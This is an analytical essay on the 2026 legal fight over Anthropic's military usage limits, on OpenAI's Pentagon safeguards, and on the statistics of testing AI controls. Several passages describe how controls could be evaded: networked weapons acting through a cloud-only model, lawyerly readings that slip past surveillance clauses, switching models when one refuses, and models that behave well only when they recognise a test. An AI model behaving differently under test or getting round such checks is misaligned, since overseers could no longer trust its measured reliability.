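In practice, Anthropic and Khlaaf's group disagree most about decision support. Anthropic lets Claude help to plan strikes as long as a person decides. Maven helped to produce about 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign. If a model got one target in 100 wrong, a list of that length would contain ten errors, which officers would have to find. Anthropic is right to allow this use only if people catch enough of these errors.

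### From refusal to blacklisting

At first, the Department did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. While those limits were in force, it granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed a $200 million agreement with it in July 2025. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

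On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said the Department would otherwise label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

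Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never publicly given a US company this label. On 4 March Michael, who was negotiating for the Department, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

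Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, protects sensitive military information systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute in a federal trial court in California. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to purchasing across the government, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in the supply of AI during a war.

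### The August ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the model's behaviour might drift as the company added data, and that the Department would be running a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

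The evidence did not support the claim about remote access. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot open it, alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Department then test before anyone uses it in operations. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining concern about Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

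Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier does not do this by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, while he was also negotiating the contract. Lin noted that the Department remained free to choose another vendor.

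### The September ruling against it

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" and called the manipulation a certainty as well as a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

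The majority then had to decide whether the Department could reasonably see this as a danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority observed that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this fear reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

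The majority also relied on Anthropic's possible influence over the software. The Department had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains each version and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The evidence of past refusals is weaker than it first appears. In one episode, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Another concerned an overseas military operation, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Steptoe says Anthropic had asserted that an operation would breach its terms. Lin says one executive asked a software vendor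 about Claude's use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. Neither episode shows Claude Gov refusing an order in combat. A measured refusal rate on lawful military requests would be better evidence.

The majority disagreed with Lin on free speech. It held that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but had not caused the exclusion, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits for years and the Department acted only when the contract talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this reasoning.

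Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because the words near it are "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* supports her with the example of a software company, which could be a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Henderson did not reach the free speech question.

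### The Department's own doubts about testing

According to Anthropic's court filing, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government's fallback argument for the exclusion was that the company would secretly build limits into a future Claude before deployment and that the Department's testing might not catch them. Katsas and Rao, the judges in the majority, had similar doubts about the technology. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

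These doubts support the critics' case more than the Department's. If tests can miss a hidden tendency to refuse, they can also miss a tendency to confuse ambulances with troop carriers, whichever company trained the model. Trusting its other vendors not to hide anything would protect the Department only against deliberate faults, and Amodei's claim about reliability concerns accidental ones.

### The request for a rehearing

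Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Two days later, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 20 October, 17 former senior national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before the formal determination and that officials supplied the reasons afterwards. They said an agency should identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and document all this before it acts. They also warned that excluding Anthropic could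 cause the government to lose access to its Mythos model.

Their warning about safeguards is the most relevant to whether controls will mature. They argued that developers will build fewer safeguards if they risk being blacklisted for any that the Department dislikes. This is a forecast, but the majority's reasoning makes it plausible. The judges based their finding of manipulation on training, which changes what Claude can do. Anthropic's contract term did not change that. A developer who reads the ruling could conclude that training a model to refuse carries more legal risk than restricting its use by contract.

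The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, opposed the rehearing. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that its brief cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models, and that the government, in an opposition filed on 18 November, said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November, and there is no sign that it had by early December.

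Whatever its outcome, the litigation will probably not show whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin recorded what Anthropic believed about Claude's limits but did not rule on whether it was right. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth's fear of refusals was reasonable. Neither court had to consider how often Claude misidentifies a target, because a model's accuracy at identifying targets does not determine whether buying it is lawful.

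### Should a vendor set military limits?

AFPI agrees with the Department about who should decide, and objects to a company in military systems "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection has force even for people who share Anthropic's worries, because the company's next chief executive may have different values. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute allows, but accepted that Claude gave real cause for concern about the vendor's reliability.

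The objection is strongest against any arrangement in which officers need the company's permission during an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed this at a meeting in December 2025, when they said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A crew with a missile approaching could not wait for such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei says the company has never objected to a particular operation.

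A fixed limit that both sides know in advance is easier to defend. Aircraft makers publish a maximum take-off weight, and nobody regards this as interfering with military command. The comparison is imperfect because a commander can overload an aircraft in an emergency and accept the risk, while Anthropic's term would have made the forbidden uses a breach of contract. But the Department could refuse the term and buy elsewhere, as it did. Amodei called that choice the Department's prerogative.

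The objection is largely right about authority, and Congress is better placed than a software company to set limits on surveillance, but this does not answer the technical claim. An air force that overrules a manufacturer's weight limit still has to find out whether the aircraft can fly, and the Department now has to find out whether each model it puts near a weapon is reliable. To keep the vendor's knowledge without giving the vendor a veto, the Department could use contracts that require each developer to hand over its test results and known failure modes, and to state the conditions in which it considers its model reliable. The Department could still go beyond those conditions, but a named official would have to sign for the decision.

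## The case for building limits into the system instead of stating them in policy

Anthropic's two limits depended on users obeying them, and the company could not have seen or stopped a breach. OpenAI says its agreement with the Department of Defense avoids this weakness because OpenAI builds the limits into the service. The principle is sound, but OpenAI has published no test results for its version, and the Department has kept most of the contract secret.

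### Signs, limiters and recorders

A speed limit sign works only if drivers obey it. Heavy lorries in the European Union also carry a limiter, which stops the engine from driving them faster than 90 km/h, and a tachograph, which records their speed and so reveals any speeding. Both work whether or not the driver agrees with the rule.

A contract term states a limit but relies on the courts to enforce it, which is slow. The frontier AI deals may not offer even that recourse. According to Poulson, OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards are Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. A vendor under such an agreement has only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman thinks technical enforcement may achieve what contract terms cannot, because it can prevent prohibited conduct in the moment.

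Technical controls have gaps too. A lorry's limiter does nothing about a driver who passes a school at 80 km/h, and a mechanic can disconnect it. Four questions help to find the gaps in any safeguard:

1. What does it block? The answer should be an action that a tester can attempt.
2. Who can switch it off? If the user can, it works only for as long as the user wants it to.
3. How would anyone see a breach? A record must reach someone outside the unit that committed it.
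4. How often does it err? This takes two figures, one for forbidden actions that it lets through and one for permitted actions that it stops.

A written rule blocks nothing by itself. It is still necessary, because engineers cannot build a limiter until someone has chosen the speed.

### What OpenAI agreed with the Department

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and described it the next day in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company has three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies on four protections, which give these answers to the four questions:

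| Protection | What it blocks | Who can switch it off | How a breach would show | How often it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on a drone or other device | OpenAI, by agreeing to supply a copy for devices | Requests pass through servers that OpenAI says it can monitor | Does not apply, as it sorts nothing |
| Safety stack | Requests and answers that the models refuse or the classifiers label as forbidden | OpenAI, by its own account | Flags and logs, if someone reads them | OpenAI has published no figure |
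| Cleared staff | Nothing, unless they have authority to stop a use | The Department, which controls their access | Staff may notice it | Unknown |
| Contract text | Nothing by itself | Both parties, by amending it | Someone has to report it | Does not apply |

OpenAI had stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It now called them stronger than those in any earlier classified agreement. But *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) described the technical systems as ones that OpenAI "plans to build", so OpenAI was at least partly comparing planned systems with software already in use.

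OpenAI's staff have a clearer role in helping the military than in overseeing it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a version of the contract dated 27 February, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under it, OpenAI's engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and may work at combatant commands. A section called "System Oversight" is fully redacted, so the public cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI's staff the power to stop a use.

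Even staff with that power would need time to use it. Suppose 10,000 analysts each send 20 requests a day and the classifiers flag one request in 200. The staff would then have 1,000 flagged requests to read each day. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, enough to occupy about seven people full time.

The contract text is looser than the red lines. OpenAI's red line forbids using its AI to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause forbids this only when the AI would act independently and "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause could allow weapons that the red line forbids.

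### The technical safeguards on Claude

OpenAI claimed that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It also said its safeguards were better than those in Anthropic's original contract. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi disputed this comparison, citing public and private sources. He said the classified version of Claude had trained refusals and classifiers that could refuse or flag a request, and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries.

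The court record supports only part of this list. Judge Lin found that Claude Gov's monitoring software could not block prompts or show Anthropic its scores. Ramasamy of Anthropic also wrote, in a court filing quoted by AI News (2026), that the company cannot see what military users type, which conflicts with the claim that its engineers could monitor queries. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it had, because the government was accusing it of having too much, but Lin's findings are consistent with Ramasamy's account.

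Claude Gov had technical safeguards, so OpenAI's claim is wrong if it meant that there were none. OpenAI is largely right, though, that the safeguards did not enforce the two limits or let Anthropic see a breach. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. A vendor with access to usage logs might have been able to find out.

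If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it gives the vendor far more power over a running system than Anthropic had. The Department's choice is therefore puzzling, because it said it feared that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks why restrictions with even stronger enforcement suddenly became acceptable. Tillipman's answer is that OpenAI's contract leaves the government to interpret the limits, which removes the risk that the vendor will disable the system mid-operation. The contract's wording does remove that risk, but a safety stack under OpenAI's full control would bring it back. Either the Department accepted the risk, or OpenAI has less control than it claims.

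### A weapon can act on a model in the cloud

OpenAI says the agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need to run the model on board (edge deployment). The published clauses do not include a cloud-only limit, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement allows the models only in "cloud networks".

A networked weapon could get around this limit while the model stays in the cloud. A drone above a road sends a picture by radio to a data centre, where the model labels an armoured vehicle and returns its position. Ordinary software on the drone turns the position into a flight path, and the drone attacks without any person having decided on the target.

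The delay and the radio link restrict what such a weapon can do. If the exchange with the cloud takes two seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres in that time, and a simple tracker on the drone could correct for that. A missile moving at 300 metres a second would travel 600 metres, so such a weapon would be useless as a ship's last defence. It would also fail whenever an enemy jammed the link. Cloud-only deployment therefore excludes weapons that must react very fast or work alone, but not slower ones with a good connection. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the limit made no difference because this kind of use would run in the cloud anyway.

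Running the model in the cloud makes monitoring possible because every request passes through servers where OpenAI can run and update classifiers. OpenAI could not do this for a copy on a drone. Neither the classifiers nor the model can determine whether an officer will review an answer, but the classifiers could check for indirect signs that no one will, such as requests from a machine's account or requests that arrive faster than anyone could read the replies.

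A more direct control would be for the firing software to reject any target that did not come with a code from a named officer's identity card. Testers could try to get past this control and count their successes, and every launch would leave a record. The Department would have to build the control and could switch it off. The code would also prove only that the officer had entered it, not that the officer had looked carefully at the target.

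### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use. The published text does not settle this. Hegseth's AI strategy treats vendors' constraints on lawful uses as obstacles, which suggests that the Department would expect the lawful use to prevail.

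In the talks with Anthropic, according to thezvi, both sides fought over the wording because they believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design a safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He does not vouch for this legal view. If it is correct, OpenAI may choose how to block unlawful requests but may not deliberately block lowful ones. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

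OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without safety guardrails. Yet Sam Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Tillipman also quotes him as hoping that OpenAI's models will be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the safeguard depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors.

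The Department has already asked for fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that contract version P00003 sought a special model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft from the Department, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement omits it. The Department also denies agreeing to the clause.

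Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did accept the clause. The records request covered only final, signed documents, and none of those released was labelled a draft. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause had been signed. Hours later, after Biddle's outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, saying that the Department needed time to investigate. The Department wanted the clause on either account, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

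Such a clause would reward the vendor for weakening the safeguard unless it came with a matching target for blocking unlawful requests. The parties could settle Tillipman's question in advance by giving a named duty officer the power to override a block and sending a record of each override to a reviewer outside the unit. The military would keep command of the operation, and the records would still show what the safety stack had failed to prevent.

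### Which year's law applies

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not widen what the Department may do. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not limit the contract to the law at that time.

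Howard and Versweyveld's first argument is about how courts read such words. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Congress then abolished the favourable accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. By their account, the Supreme Court held that the clause required the banks to obey new laws as they arose. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date can write a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, but OpenAI has not published one.

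Their second argument is that the government cannot bargain away its power to legislate. In *Louisville & N. R. Co. v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given the Mottleys free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court ruled that the Mottleys could not enforce the agreement.

The first argument is stronger. *Mottley* shows that a new prohibition can override an old contract, whereas OpenAI's problem would be a new law or policy that permits more. A promise by the Department never to use a product in a certain way would take no power from Congress. But the published clause contains no such promise. It depends on what Department policy requires, which the Department can change.

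The contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date. thezvi sees an argument that this holds the contract to the directive's current wording, though he thinks the directive is not much of a barrier in practice. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence citing the directive as a statement of fact that imposes no duty on either side. The disagreement could soon matter because the White House has ordered an update of the directive.

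A technical control would not change automatically with the law. If OpenAI trained a classifier to block a fixed list of actions, the classifier would keep blocking them after Congress or the Department made them lawful. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to update the classifier, and the Department would have a good argument that the contract required OpenAI to do so.

### Teaching a classifier what is lawful

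A classifier can learn to recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe by its wording. But whether a search of personal data is lawful often depends on facts that are not in the request, such as how the government obtained the data and what authority the user is working under.

The amendment of 2 March states that the Department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new language was an improvement and went beyond current law. He then played an unscrupulous government lawyer looking for a way around it, in remarks quoted by thezvi.

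Carson's example is a request for the names of people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. His imaginary lawyer argues that searching data the government has already bought is not "surveillance", because surveillance law uses that word for intercepting communications. The lawyer also argues that this is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words suggest following someone over time and this is a single search. On this reading, the contract would allow the search.

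The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Laperruque reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. The executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for why such purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them. Because the government will not disclose its legal standard, OpenAI cannot train a classifier to apply it.

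OpenAI can train a classifier on visible features of a request, such as an American address, a question about worship or a list of a thousand phone numbers. A rule that flags every request for information about people's movements in the United States would catch Carson's example, however lawyers classified it. It would also catch a lawful search for a missing soldier, and someone would have to decide whether to allow it. thezvi thinks the amendment helps because it gives OpenAI grounds to build a safety stack around its own reading of the wording.

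The amendment also bars the National Security Agency and the Department's other intelligence agencies from using the service without a new agreement. This looks easier to enforce, because the system can refuse their accounts. But Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence officer from having a colleague elsewhere in the Department run the request. And as Nolan reports, military units may do very similar analysis under a different part of the law, so blocking an agency does not necessarily stop the analysis.

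### Who can check

OpenAI says its architecture lets it "independently verify" that no one crosses its red lines. That verification may be independent of the Department, but outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the public needs independent assessments.

Outsiders have little information beyond stated policy. Poulson notes that Other Transaction Agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of records, but many are heavily redacted. Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raises the concern that Congress and the public lack information about how the Department uses these tools.

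Some secrecy is justified, because an adversary who knew exactly what a classifier looked for could avoid it. But auditors with security clearances could still test the safety stack and publish its error rates. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI itself supported annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls" in a letter to California's governor. Opening OpenAI's military safety stack to the same kind of audit would answer much of the criticism.

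### What other vendors agreed

Google signed a classified agreement in late April that seems to give the Department more freedom. *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, a Decoder article citing The Information, reports that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In practice, then, the government can have the safeguards loosened. Google also has no right under the contract to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

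Google's agreement with the Pentagon states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that ignoring this wording would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google describes the deal as access to its commercial models, with no custom work or model development, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*.

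Less is known about xAI's terms. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents released from xAI or Google. It was still waiting for their equivalents of OpenAI's classified contract, so this is weak evidence that their terms lack oversight provisions.

GenAI.mil offers custom versions of ChatGPT and Grok, called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. One aim is to keep military data out of the systems that process consumers' data, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved. Such tests do not show how often a model complies with a forbidden request. Both models are also for unclassified work, so they provide little evidence about the safeguards on the classified networks.

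Eight companies are on those networks, so if a strict safety stack in one model, such as ChatGPT, blocks a request, an officer may be able to try another, such as Gemini. OpenAI would have kept its own technology out of the task, which may be all it promised, but the Department's conduct would be the same. A limit on the Department itself would have to apply to every model, through software the Department runs or through a law.

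### Which uses to permit, and who decides

Engineers can limit a lorry to 90 km/h, but they do not decide how fast lorries should go. Better classifiers could likewise enforce either a ban on searching purchased location data about Americans or a rule that allows such searches with a senior officer's approval, but their accuracy is no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

In a July statement of principles quoted by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the role of companies is to "help inform" such decisions, "not make them alone". It also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Tillipman would also leave these questions to Congress and the courts, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it and either side can reopen it.

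Until Congress or the Department acts, the vendor has to decide which uses to allow. thezvi notes that Altman has said it is not up to OpenAI to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Department considered them legal. OpenAI cannot refuse an order as unconstitutional without interpreting the Constitution. Training a classifier requires similar judgements, because someone has to label each example as allowed or forbidden. If neither Congress nor the Department has set a clear rule for a case like Carson's, OpenAI's employees will in effect write one when they choose the label.

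## How much testing it takes to show that a control works

OpenAI has published no error rate for its safety stack, and Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon without defining how much is sufficient. A developer who calls a control mature for a particular use should be able to state the highest failure rate acceptable for that use and run enough realistic trials to show that the true rate is unlikely to be higher. Showing this for a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes a few thousand trials, which a computer can often run in a day. Nobody can run enough trials to confirm the much lower failure rates required for airliners, so engineers have to rely on other evidence.

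### The rule of three

Suppose a targeting program has a hard limit that should block any strike inside a no-strike zone. Testers attempt 3,000 such strikes in simulation, and the limit blocks every one. The limit may still have a fault too rare to show up in that many attempts, so the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that it is zero.

To find the ceiling, call the chance of failure on each trial *p*. The chance that a single trial succeeds is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk that luck will mislead them, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

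(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a control doesn't fail in any of *n* trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* trials would have no failures.

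Showing that a control fails no more than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the control fails once, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim, and if it fails twice, they need about 6,300.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Clean trials per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
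| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 10,000 |

The right limit on the error rate depends on how often people use the system and how much harm an error does. At about 1,000 targets a day, the pace of Maven's first day in the Iran campaign, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about one wrong target a day, and 1 in 100,000 means about one every 100 days.

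A no-strike rule that blocked every strike anywhere would pass this test perfectly, so testers also need trials of permitted strikes.

### Fitting the trials into 30 days

Running 3,000 trials within Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models means running 100 a day. That is easy, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. If an analyst needs five minutes per answer, checking 100 takes a little over eight hours, about one working day. Checking 10,000 answers a day would take more than 100 people.

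Testers can save most of this labour by working out the correct answers once and reusing the questions on the next model. But a developer who has seen the questions may train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the model will then do better on the test than in use, so some questions have to be new and secret each time.

Test results apply only to the version tested. A new model may make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. If the leading model changes every month, as Michael says, a 30-day test will finish at about the time the tested model becomes obsolete. For a hard limit in separate code, more of the evidence remains valid because the code stays the same when the model changes. Testers should still check the connection between the two, since a new model might write coordinates in a format that the old code misreads.

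Frequent replacement also gives unreliable models more chances to pass by luck. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the Department tested 20 such models in a year, it could expect one to pass. A developer who kept making trivial changes and repeating the test would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A test report should therefore list the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

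### Why the real failure rate may be much higher

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test data often come in clusters. Suppose testers take 3,000 pictures from videos of ten vehicles. If the software recognises each vehicle either in all its pictures or in none, the testers have in effect run ten trials. Ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 4.

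The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. Engineers at the time had no method for using tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

Suppose an image recogniser makes one error in 10,000 pictures in clear air and one in 20 in smoke. If 1% of the test pictures contain smoke, the test will correctly show about one error in 1,700 for those conditions. In a battle where half the pictures contain smoke, the same software will make about one error in 40.

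OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It concluded that a test should match the mix and length of real tasks, and says that improving the model's performance on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This gives some support to Hegseth's case for learning by fielding, although OpenAI started with limited use inside the company, where it could pause access.

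Testing is harder when an enemy is looking for the conditions in which a control fails. A camouflage pattern that always defeats a recogniser might appear by chance in only one picture in a million, so a random sample of 300,000 pictures would probably not contain it. But an enemy that discovered the pattern could put it on every vehicle, and the measured error rate would no longer predict how often the recogniser fails. A more useful measure is how much time and skill an attacker needs to find an input that defeats the control.

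Unlike an artillery fuse, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds for blocking. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind will make testers more confident without showing how the model behaves outside tests.

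DARPA, the Department's research agency, has a programme called AI Quantified (AIQ) that seeks mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. Any such guarantee would have to state which inputs it covers, and those inputs are very hard to specify for a drone searching a town.

### What testing alone cannot show

Airliners need failure rates far lower than 1 in 100,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such rates. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

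One way round the problem that Butler and Finelli considered is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forwards. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the airliner standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can also introduce a new fault. The only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time again.

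Their own data came from a command and control system, a type of software used by militaries. After 40 failures and fixes, the average time to the next failure was about 290 units of running time. After 130, it was about 1,050. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The large faults appear early, and the many small ones that remain take longer and longer to find.

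Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version errs once in a million runs and their errors are unrelated, two will err together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than this assumption predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. It is therefore risky to assume that two vendors' models won't make the same mistakes.

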